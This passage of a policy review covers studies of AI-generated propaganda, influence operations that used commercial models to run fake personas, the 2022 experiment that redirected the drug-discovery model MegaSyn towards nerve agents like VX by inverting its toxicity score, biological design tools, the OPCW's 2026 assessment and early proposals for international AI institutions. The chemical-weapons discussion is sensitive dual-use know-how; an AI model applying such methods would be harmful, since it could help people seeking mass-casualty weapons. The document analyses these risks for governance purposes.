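Later experiments support the prediction that language models can write persuasive propaganda. *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from real covert campaigns with articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same topics. About 24 per cent of Americans who read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3, released in 2020, was therefore already almost as persuasive as the professionals, at least on subjects most readers knew little about.

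The effects are smaller when people have already thought about an issue. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments with machine-written arguments about smoking bans, assault weapons, a carbon tax and other policies. The arguments typically moved support by 2 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as arguments written by ordinary people. The effects were larger among readers who already leaned towards the policy.

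Making models larger has increased their persuasiveness less than one might expect. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models of their day, were not significantly more persuasive than the much smaller Qwen1.5-7B. Size seemed to help only by making a model more likely to write coherently, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side, which the best models already did almost every time. The tests used single messages, so they don't show whether stronger models would be more persuasive in conversation.

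The evidence on whether tailoring and conversation make AI more persuasive is mixed. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments in which AI tried to change the minds of nearly 3,700 American adults with a generic argument, an argument tailored to the reader or an interactive chat. All three shifted opinions, but tailoring and conversation added little to the effect of the generic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations were considerably more persuasive than static messages. Personalisation again made little difference. Training a model to persuade had a much larger effect, increasing its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, but the most persuasive models also made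 more false claims.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to read or chat, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. AI companies' reports on the operations they have shut down suggest that this is a serious obstacle. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments, translate text and fix code. None appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. One Russian network gave itself away by posting the model's refusals of its requests.

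These reports, like OpenAI's count of GPT-3 misuse, include only what a company notices on its own service, so they miss propagandists who run an openly available model on their own computers.

An operation that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 comes closer to the predictions from the 2021 workshop. A firm that sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. None of their posts went viral, but the operators were trying to build influence gradually, so the lack of viral posts does not show whether they succeeded.

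## The 2022 demonstration that a drug-discovery model could propose toxic compounds

Nearly all misuse research from 2019 to 2022 dealt with text, and the best-known exception came from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, set its drug-discovery software to look for poisons instead of drugs. Within six hours, the software had generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. At least one of the 2023 proposals for international institutions cites the experiment.

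### An invitation from the Spiez Laboratory

The Spiez Laboratory is Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years it holds a conference on scientific advances that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was invited in 2020 to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI.

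The company looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had never considered the question, although the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They decided to test it on their own software, MegaSyn. They published the result in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory.

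### How the software works

MegaSyn is a generative model trained on a large collection of known molecules to produce plausible new ones, much as a language model produces sentences. There are far too many possible molecules to examine one by one, so a scoring function guides the search. The generator proposes some molecules, other models predict their properties, and the function combines each molecule's predictions into a single score. The generator then proposes more molecules similar to those with high scores, and the cycle repeats.

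In ordinary use, a molecule scores higher if it seems likely to act on the chosen target in the body and lower if it seems likely to be toxic. In the simplest form, the score is activity minus toxicity. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, that two molecules both have a predicted activity of 8, but one has a predicted toxicity of 1 and the other of 9. They score 7 and −1, so the search moves towards the safer one. Changing the minus to a plus makes the scores 9 and 17, so the search moves towards the more toxic one. The rest of the program can stay the same. Ekins compared the change to turning a one into a zero, according to a column by Lisa Jarvis in The Japan Times (2022).

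The toxicity predictions make such a tool dual-use. A drug company needs them to avoid harming patients, but the more accurate they are, the better they can also guide a search for poisons. The two aims can be very close, since VX acts on the same target in the body as some Alzheimer's medicines. The company had previously used MegaSyn to look for such medicines.

### What the team found and what it left undone

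Urbina and Ekins ran the altered program overnight on a 2015 Mac. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins that reproduces the article, reports that 40,000 molecules met the team's threshold. The team compared them with public databases and recognised VX and many other known chemical warfare agents. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that these would be more toxic than the known agents.

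The model generated VX and other nerve agents that were not in its training data, which shows that a generator of this kind can arrive at a real weapon without having been trained on one. Finding VX itself was less surprising than some of the coverage implied, because the team had steered the search towards molecules like it.

The team did not make or test any of the molecules, and it did not investigate whether or how the new ones could be made. The claim that they were more toxic than VX rests on a predicted lethal dose, the amount that would kill half of a group of test animals. That prediction is more doubtful because the new molecules differed markedly from those used to train the toxicity model, and such models tend to be least reliable on compounds unlike their training data. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022)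 omits some of this caution, referring to "40,000 molecules that were highly toxic" without the word "predicted".

After seeing the scores, both men felt uneasy and decided not to narrow the list further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown the threat was possible.

Spiez reviewed and approved the article before submission, the team removed details, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. The process took five months. It closely resembled the pre-publication risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues sketched in 2018, except that an outside government laboratory took part. The journal then accidentally released the article before telling the team.

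### Whether anyone needs a new nerve agent

Critics objected almost immediately that a poisoner has no use for a new nerve agent because the old ones are deadly enough. Jarvis quotes Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs for Science, as saying that people could "save themselves a lot of trouble" by making sarin or VX. In the most detailed critique, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) adds that an attacker who used a known agent could more plausibly deny responsibility. The usual antidotes would also work against a new nerve agent, because it would affect the body in the same way as the old ones.

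This is a good answer to the headlines about thousands of new poisons, but it is weaker where an attacker would gain something from novelty. Governments control dangerous chemicals largely through lists, and von Csefalvay concedes that attackers would be interested in an agent that needed no listed ingredients or escaped standard detection methods. He denies that current models could help with this, but earlier work contradicts him on ingredients. Jarvis points out that researchers at Northwestern University had shown about ten years earlier that an algorithm could find ways around the regulated materials for known agents. Unlike MegaSyn, which invented molecules, that software planned how to make them. The objection therefore counts against using AI to invent toxic molecules, but not against using it to plan their synthesis.

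Jarvis also mentions that people could use similar models to find illegal drugs that are potent and hard to detect. Drug dealers have a commercial reason to want new substances, whereas terrorists mostly don't.

### Making, delivering and testing a weapon

Turning a list of toxic molecules into a weapon is difficult. Chris Bassil, a medical researcher, noted in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that drug developers struggle with raw materials, stability and manufacturing, which is partly why AI alone had not produced miracle cures. He expected the same obstacles to hold back "apocalyptic poisons", at least in the near term. Von Csefalvay writes that some drug candidates did well in clinical trials but never reached patients because nobody found an affordable way to make them in quantity. A weapon also has to survive storage and handling and behave predictably on release,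 so the most toxic molecule may not make the best weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that theoretical possibilities can fail in practice.

The team had conceded part of this in the article, writing that a would-be poisoner still needs some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. But it argued that the later steps were getting easier. Commercial and free software could plan how to make a molecule, and hundreds of companies made chemicals to order with few checks on what they made. Laboratories that could design, make and test molecules automatically were also under development.

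Rosenzweig (2022), a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. He argued that drug companies routinely make substances designed by computer, so there was no reason to think that making poisons this way would be less feasible. His article reads the lethal-dose scale backwards, treating a high figure as the dangerous one. The inference is also hasty, because a drug company has chemists, suppliers and legal protection, and a poisoner may have none of these.

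The difficulty of making a weapon is therefore a strong objection when the attacker is one person or a small group. It matters much less for a government with its own laboratories, though such a government could also design molecules without a small company's software. Von Csefalvay makes the same point and adds that states have long been able to do this but have achieved little by it. This claim is hard to check, since a successful programme would be secret.

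The predictions may also be wrong. Jarvis notes that software could not yet predict how a new molecule would behave inside a human body, and that finding out still takes trial and error. If one in a hundred candidates were as toxic as predicted, the list would contain 400 poisons. But an attacker who picked at random would have to make and test about a hundred molecules, on average, to find one, which would be far more work than making a known agent.

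None of this affects the team's central claim, that the model was easy to redirect. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, notes that the experiment showed this but did not show that the molecules were toxic. Von Csefalvay also accepts the claim. He calls the article "trivial genius", because anyone in the field would know that a program for reducing toxicity can also increase it, and he puts the cost at about 100 dollars of rented computing.

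The critics and the team disagree more about the demonstration's implications. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hindered research without making anyone safer. Ekins told Scientific American that the team did not want to portray the tools as bad, "because they actually do have a lot of value", and presented the work as a first step in drawing attention to the problem.

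If von Csefalvay is right about how obvious the idea was, few attackers were in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to use the idea but not to think of it themselves, so publishing it added little risk. The benefit of publishing depended on whether professional drug designers had already thought about misuse, and at least two of them had not.

### The safeguards the team proposed

The article recommended that scientific conferences discuss the problem and that researchers describe possible misuse when they apply for funding or submit papers. It suggested that companies adopt a code of conduct modelled on The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for chemists, under which they would train their staff and secure their technology. It also said universities should teach more ethics, especially to computing students, and suggested a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic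 molecules for non-medical purposes to the authorities.

The team based its main technical proposal on OpenAI's waiting list, content filter and monitoring for GPT-3. The team suggested that developers of chemistry models offer them through an API and release code and data only on request. Ekins told Scientific American that such a service could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many each user generated. His company would apply such restrictions to any model it made public.

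In February 2023, the same four researchers published a list of ten recommendations. It repeated most of the earlier ones and added a few, including keeping a human in the loop and federated learning, which here meant training a model on encrypted data without decrypting it. The last recommendation was to regulate the software in industry and universities, which went beyond the voluntary measures of the year before.

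Structured access suits chemistry less well than it suited GPT-3, which few organisations could afford to copy. MegaSyn was similar to open-source software that anyone could download, and it ran on an old desktop computer. The company could keep MegaSyn from people who might misuse it, but it could not stop them from using the substitutes. Jarvis reports a partial remedy suggested by Connor Coley, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which developers would let everyone use certain models but keep the code private so that users could not alter them.

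Others doubted the proposals for opposite reasons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, opened with the experiment and argued that good intentions and better training would not be enough to govern such threats without attention to the social setting in which scientists work. The company's story supports that argument. Its scientists meant well and had long experience, but nobody had given them a reason to think about weapons until the invitation from Spiez.

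### The response from governments

Officials took an interest at once. In March 2022 the team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ekins's slides list a talk in June to the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and an invitation in August from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The FBI also telephoned. In 2023 Ekins travelled to Brazil as part of an initiative sponsored by the US State Department. None of these contacts placed any obligation on anyone who made or used the software.

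The list also includes an invitation to speak in The Hague in June 2022, at a workshop on AI in chemistry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has its headquarters there. The OPCW was already following AI before the experiment. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces its interest back to 2012, when its Scientific Advisory Board remarked on the growth of chemical databases. The board discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and included a section on AI and big data in its 2018 report. It held the June 2022 workshop to follow up a recommendation from that report.

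So a treaty-backed international body was paying attention to AI well before ChatGPT. In those years it looked at AI's benefits for inspectors and industry as well as its risks, and it was not proposing to govern AI as such.

Ekins later became less sure about the exercise. In his slides, he credits the article with increasing discussion of dual-use research but asks whether the exercise should have happened at all. He recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting such work, and wonders whether restrictions on AI might become part of a broader attack on science.

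### Small specialised models and large general ones

On the four questions, the experiment looks unlike anything else in the period. The threat was misuse that could kill large numbers of people, and AGI played no part. The team addressed its remedies mainly to scientists, companies and universities, although the occasion was international and two arms-control treaties were the background.

The most important feature of the experiment for the later debate is the kind of AI it used. MegaSyn is built only for drug discovery, and the experiment took six hours on a Mac. Many proposals from 2023 onwards would apply to frontier models, or to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. However strict, the compute cap in the treaty of November 2023 would not affect a program like MegaSyn, and monitoring data centres would not reveal it.

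Specialised and general-purpose models also help different people. A specialised model works with molecules, proteins or genomes, and its output is of little use to someone who cannot interpret it or act on it in a laboratory, so it mainly extends what experts can do. A large language model explains things in plain language and answers follow-up questions, so the main worry is that it will help people who lack training.

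CSET used roughly this division in an assessment of biological risks in autumn 2023, which treated chatbots separately from biological design tools and scientifically naive users separately from knowledgeable ones. CSET began by observing that malicious people could already get the information and resources to cause biological harm without AI. The important question is therefore how much AI adds to what each kind of user could already do. For knowledgeable users, CSET thought design tools might reduce laboratory work by picking out the most promising candidates for testing. The Urbina experiment fits that description, except that its candidates existed only on the computer.

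### Biological design tools

Specialised models have advanced further in biology than the 2022 article might suggest. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models trained on biological sequences, structures and images that can now design working proteins not found in nature. It also notes that models increasingly predict results that once required long series of laboratory experiments. Researchers have also used language models of DNA to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. This raised concern that someone might try a similar approach with viruses that could cause a pandemic.

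In biology, as in chemistry, beneficial and harmful tasks are closely related. A model that helps scientists design an antibody against a virus has learned something about how the virus attaches to its target, and that knowledge is useful for both purposes. But a pathogen that spreads from person to person could do far more damage than a chemical released in one place.

This difference has influenced what researchers want developers to check. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue that evaluations should focus on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and take place before a developer releases the model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* calls for reviews of risks and benefits to begin even earlier, before a model is finished, a view Ekins had already reached about his own experiment.

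*Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers another approach, which is to withhold hazardous information from the data used to train chemical models. It also observes that dual-use research has paid much less attention to chemistry than to biology. The Urbina experiment suggests a limit to withholding data, because the program proposed nerve agents that were not in its training data. For censorship to work, developers would therefore need to remove or obscure more than the known weapons, which could make the model worse at predicting the toxicity of ordinary drugs and pesticides.

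### Language models and people without training

The evidence on language models has become more concerning since CSET's assessment, though it does not show that a novice with a chatbot can make a weapon. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of the field, discusses evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on tasks related to biological threats. The basic information was already accessible without the models, which helped more with troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced laboratory workers rarely write down. Other researchers found that language models would produce pathways for making an explosive and a nerve agent.

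The finding about tacit knowledge is the more important of the two. Critics of the Urbina experiment were right that a written procedure was never the main obstacle, and a model that repeats one adds little to what a library already offers. If a model can tell a beginner why a step failed, it weakens the critics' best argument. The review still counts specialised equipment, controlled ingredients and hands-on expertise as real limits, but it predicts that general-purpose models will erode them.

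Helping someone on a test is different from helping them complete a long physical project. A person may answer questions better with a model and still contaminate a sample, fail to obtain an ingredient or attract police attention. Evaluations that use only written questions don't measure these obstacles, so they tend to overstate the danger from novices. They may understate the danger from people who already have basic laboratory skills and need help only with particular problems.

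The line between general-purpose and specialised models is also becoming less clear. The OPCW describes AI agents that can pursue a broad objective over long periods and coordinate the design, evaluation and improvement of molecules with little human guidance. In such a system, a general-purpose model could operate specialised software for someone who does not know how to use it. Safeguards could lead the general-purpose model to refuse the task, but they would not stop an expert from running the specialised software directly.

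### The OPCW's assessment in 2026

The OPCW's report of March 2026 is the fullest treatment of these questions by a treaty body. A working group of 15 experts from 14 member states prepared it in 2025, after a meeting of AI specialists and a global conference in Morocco in 2024. The report calls the Urbina experiment "widely cited" and concludes from it that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals. This claim is narrower than those in the 2022 headlines and better supported by the evidence.

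The working group was more concerned about combinations of tools than about molecule generators alone. In a cloud laboratory, machines carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. Someone who used AI to design a molecule and plan its synthesis could order the work from such a laboratory without handling the ingredients or buying equipment. Authorities who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. Automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but commercial versions were making them easier to use. The team had cited this trend in 2022 in response to its critics, and four years later the OPCW took it seriously enough to recommend regular monitoring and practical exercises.

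Companies that sell chemical design software vary widely in their safeguards. Some platforms are open to the public and don't check who is using them. The OPCW's experts suggested that vendors verify customers' identities and purposes, block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Developers of the largest general-purpose models already do some of this, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Makers of specialised tools are often small companies or university groups, which may have no security staff.

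The OPCW cannot require these companies to do anything. The working group recommended that OPCW staff keep an up-to-date list of vendors, tell them about the risks and encourage better practices. It also wanted a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or the use of anonymous connections for sensitive requests. A government would have to turn any of this into law. Only the company running the service could see some of the signs, and nobody would see them if a person ran open-source software at home, as Urbina and Ekins could have done.

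The working group recommended that the OPCW do something like the original experiment for defensive purposes. Thousands of chemicals related to known agents may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls. The group suggested using AI to map them and to look for ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients, so that inspectors could find the gaps in the treaty's lists before an attacker did. This proposal assumes that novelty matters to someone trying to evade controls, contrary to the view that known agents make new ones irrelevant. The map would also be worth stealing, so the OPCW would face the same decisions about secrecy that Spiez and the journal faced in 2022.

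Cooperation continued after the report. In September 2026, China hosted a four-day international workshop in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety. At the opening, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng offered to work with other countries on AI tools that would support the ban on chemical weapons, according to People's Daily's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

Biological weapons have no equivalent of the OPCW. In a message to a meeting in Geneva in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop them. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify that states comply.

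## Proposals for international AI institutions before 2023

Some proposals for international AI institutions before 2023 were about AGI, but others were motivated by biased algorithms, autonomous weapons or conflicting national laws. Even the most AGI-centred proposal also warned about malicious hackers. This is some evidence against the claim that governance turned from AGI to misuse in 2023.

### Standards and expert panels

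In December 2017, two months before the report on malicious use, *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) called for one international regulator for all applications of AI. Chidambaram's reasons were AI's effects on society, the economy and culture, and lawmakers' difficulty in keeping up with it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised their earlier paper proposing an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. They mostly list dangers of AI already in use: discriminatory decisions, loss of privacy and the decay of human skills. They also mention autonomous weapons and a race in which companies and countries cut corners on safety. Their case doesn't depend on whether AI will "ultimately destroy mankind", a question they raise in passing.

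Erdélyi and Goldsmith's argument for acting internationally would apply to almost any technology whose effects cross borders. When each country writes its own rules, the rules conflict, which causes serious difficulties for people subject to more than one set. A government also has little ability, and often little desire, to control the effects of its policies abroad. Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted an organisation where governments, companies and academics could discuss policy and set standards before national approaches diverged. By 2020 they accepted that an existing body might do the job instead.

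France and Canada announced their International Panel on AI in December 2018. LawAI describes two similar proposals from researchers. Mialhe wanted a large, global group of experts to inform discussion and coordination between governments. Kemp and others suggested a panel that would track and forecast progress in AI, publish an assessment every three years and produce quicker reports on urgent issues. A panel could do this work for any danger from AI, and LawAI's account does not single one out. In 2023, Ho and others proposed a similar panel, the Commission on Frontier AI.

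The French and Canadian panel became the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. Its working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, thought the partnership's link to the OECD and emphasis on human rights showed a wish to exclude China. The United States at first refused to join because of the possible effect on business, then joined to counter China's approach to AI. This suggests that rivalry between states influenced the partnership more than fear of AGI or misuse did.

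LawAI also reports a practical objection to copying the IPCC. Governments set up the IPCC after almost two decades of joint scientific assessments, and researchers agree less about some AI risks than about the climate.

Other researchers focused more on how to organise institutions than on any one danger. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked to history for lessons in institutional design.

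### A treaty for benevolent AGI

The clearest AGI-centred proposal was *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018). It appeared in February 2018, the same month as the report on malicious use, in a journal published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. "MAD" is mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will launch a nuclear attack if the other can destroy it in return. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy feared an arms race to build the first AGI, and thought this kind of deterrence would not be enough once a state had one.

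Much of Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's reasoning concerns deliberate harm. They argued that even if people kept control of an AGI, a belligerent state could use it to work out how best to wreck a rival's economy, or to write code that would disrupt power grids and communications around the world. They also considered "rogue actors", individuals or small groups who might build an AGI without safety precautions or with malicious intent. As examples, they cited terrorists who had converted commercial drones into weapons. They also cited WannaCry, ransomware that had recently spread through computers worldwide, and asked readers to imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead.

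Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy preferred that countries build the world's first and only AGI together, in a joint project modeled on the International Space Station. The project would run through a special UN agency, under a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" ratified by every UN member. If countries were not ready for that, a global watchdog would track AGI projects run by states and companies, with legal authority to freeze or end those that broke the treaty. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought the watchdog was less likely to be created, since it is easier to get people to cooperate on a project than to set up a body that forbids things. They also mentioned a "Nanny AI" that would monitor and delay other projects, but warned that it would bring its own risks.

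The space station is a weak precedent for a joint AGI project. Its members kept their own space programmes and gave up little by joining, whereas a state that gave up its own AGI project would lose the chance of a decisive advantage. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy admitted that a joint AGI would need better coordination than the station does. The watchdog might encourage risk-taking, because it would collect information about each team's progress, and they cite a model of technology races in which teams take more risks when they know more about one another's progress. They replied that this happens only if nations are seeking an advantage, but that is when a watchdog would be needed.

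### Talks on autonomous weapons

While these researchers were designing new institutions, governments were already discussing AI under an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2016 its members established a group of government experts to consider lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The group was still meeting in 2019.

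These talks are strong evidence that international discussion went beyond AGI before 2023. The weapons need only narrow abilities, such as recognising a vehicle, and armies would use them on purpose. But their use only partly fits the category of misuse. The laws of war permit some deliberate killing, so much of the argument is over whether a person remains in control, and an attack on the wrong target may be an accident.

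Brundage and colleagues had thought a strong ban on autonomous weapons unlikely, but Chesterman was more hopeful. States had already given up chemical and biological weapons and limited blinding ones, and he saw no reason why such a ban could not be achieved if it bound everyone equally. These precedents help show that a ban is possible, but a state can hide a change in a drone's software more easily than a chemical weapons plant.

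### The Baruch Plan

Several writers looked to nuclear history for a model of a stronger institution. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. They wanted to know how governments behave when a dangerous new technology makes radical cooperation seem necessary, and did not propose such a body for AI.

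In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the US State Department. They believed that inspectors alone could not prevent countries from secretly making atomic bombs. Under their plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and similar materials and carry out all dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The experts wrongly thought that nuclear material could be treated to make it useless for weapons, and their plan let countries run power stations on material treated in this way.

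Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in June. It would have left mining to private companies, punished violators swiftly and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed a ban requiring states to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

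Zaidi and Dafoe thought the plan would have failed for any one of several reasons, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. They were surprised that the idea had got as far as it did. A frightening technology and a recent war had turned a scheme that would normally have looked naive into official American policy, and even people who cared mainly about national power supported it.

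Zaidi and Dafoe also listed reasons to distrust the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments ran early nuclear research in secret, while companies lead the development of AI and people already use it across the economy. Nuclear tests and supply chains are easier to monitor than AI development. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, but the accident risks of AI are harder to see. A country also gains less from additional nuclear weapons once it is sure it can strike back after an attack, and nobody knows of a similar limit to the value of better AI. Most of these differences suggest that AI would be harder to control. Because the Baruch Plan is a single case, Zaidi and Dafoe drew their lessons more from how decisions were made than from the outcome.

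The study addresses powerful technologies generally, though it cites work on superintelligence and was written with threats to human existence in mind. It describes the risks as "misuse and accident", so that pairing was already part of a discussion of international control in March 2021.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) applies the nuclear analogy to superintelligent AI and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

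### Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, modeled his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which followed the Baruch Plan and was founded in 1957. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread peaceful nuclear technology instead of concentrating it in one authority. Countries without nuclear weapons would get help with peaceful uses in return for promising not to seek the bomb and letting inspectors check. The nuclear powers kept their advantage for the time being.

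Chesterman imagined an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would enforce a few "red lines". He thought general global regulation of AI was unrealistic and probably undesirable, and he expected industry to write most technical standards. But he did not trust companies to police themselves. Google had recently set up an outside ethics council and closed it in less than two weeks. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 could expect their moratorium to hold because nearly all worked for public institutions and most of the leading ones could meet in one place. AI researchers were too numerous and competitive to expect the same.

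The proposal's most important red line was the "weaponization" of AI, a term Chesterman used in two senses. Narrowly, it meant lethal weapons without meaningful human control. Broadly, it meant any AI system that posed a real risk of being impossible to control or contain, such as a superintelligence. A state that deploys autonomous weapons intends to harm its enemies, whereas a system that escapes its makers' control is an accident risk, even if it does as much damage as a weapon.

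Chesterman was much more definite about the narrow sense. He saw no immediate danger of an uncontrollable general AI, though he noted that computer viruses had often got out of control. He therefore suggested that states agree on the principle of human control and periodically review progress towards general AI to decide whether to limit further research. General AI was one of his reasons for wanting an agency, but he expected it to take up little of the agency's early work.

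Another red line, which bears more directly on everyday misuse, would require states to prevent anyone from deploying an AI system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Under existing international law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries and warn them if it happens. A state that does this is not responsible for the malicious acts of private people on its territory. Even this limited duty is hard to enforce when nobody can tell who launched a harmful system, as governments had found with cybercrime.

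Chesterman compared the remedy to the transponders that identify aircraft. An AI system might announce itself or carry a digital signature that nobody was allowed to remove. He doubted that public registers, like those Amsterdam and Helsinki started in 2020, could work on a large scale, because they might have to list every computer program. Since skilled attackers would evade any labelling rule, the agency would collect and share information about rogue systems, much as the IAEA has kept a database on nuclear trafficking since 1995. He conceded that finding those responsible might be impossible.

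The agency would also coordinate the response to emergencies. States would have to report any AI system that was out of control and threatened other countries, though Chesterman did not expect them to be forthcoming. The Soviet Union had at first concealed the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states agreed to report nuclear accidents only afterwards. He thought they would probably accept a similar duty for AI soon after the first real emergency, if not before.

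For the agency's structure, he again followed the IAEA, where a board drawn from some of the member states meets five times a year and oversees the staff. This lets the IAEA act more effectively than if it had to wait for the annual conference of all members. The UN Security Council could step in if an AI emergency threatened international peace.

The bargain is the weakest part of the analogy. Nuclear technology was scarce in 1957, so access to it was a valuable reward for giving up weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out that AI is already in use around the world and has lower barriers to entry, which makes access a smaller inducement. Chesterman recognised that the United States and China were wary of outside constraints, and that the IAEA had hardly affected the arms race between the superpowers. His best argument for cooperation between the United States and China is that neither can keep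 its lead for ever, and both would be in danger if everyone had autonomous weapons.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Chesterman's agency is mainly for restraining states. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a different argument for global governance, which starts with individuals. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because people can't uninvent things.

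Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the ingredients from circulation. Some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation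 means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes several ways the world could be vulnerable. The "easy nukes" case is misuse by individuals or small groups. Two other cases are structural risks, in which powerful states might have strong incentives to strike first, or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. A technology could also cause a disaster that nobody had foreseen, which would be an accident.

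For easy nukes, the argument continues by ruling out alternatives. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if able to. In a world of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If only one person in a thousand has the ability, and ability is unrelated to motive, about eight attackers remain. Eight attackers with bombs that each destroy one city would not devastate civilisation, but one attacker with a pathogen that could kill billions would be enough.

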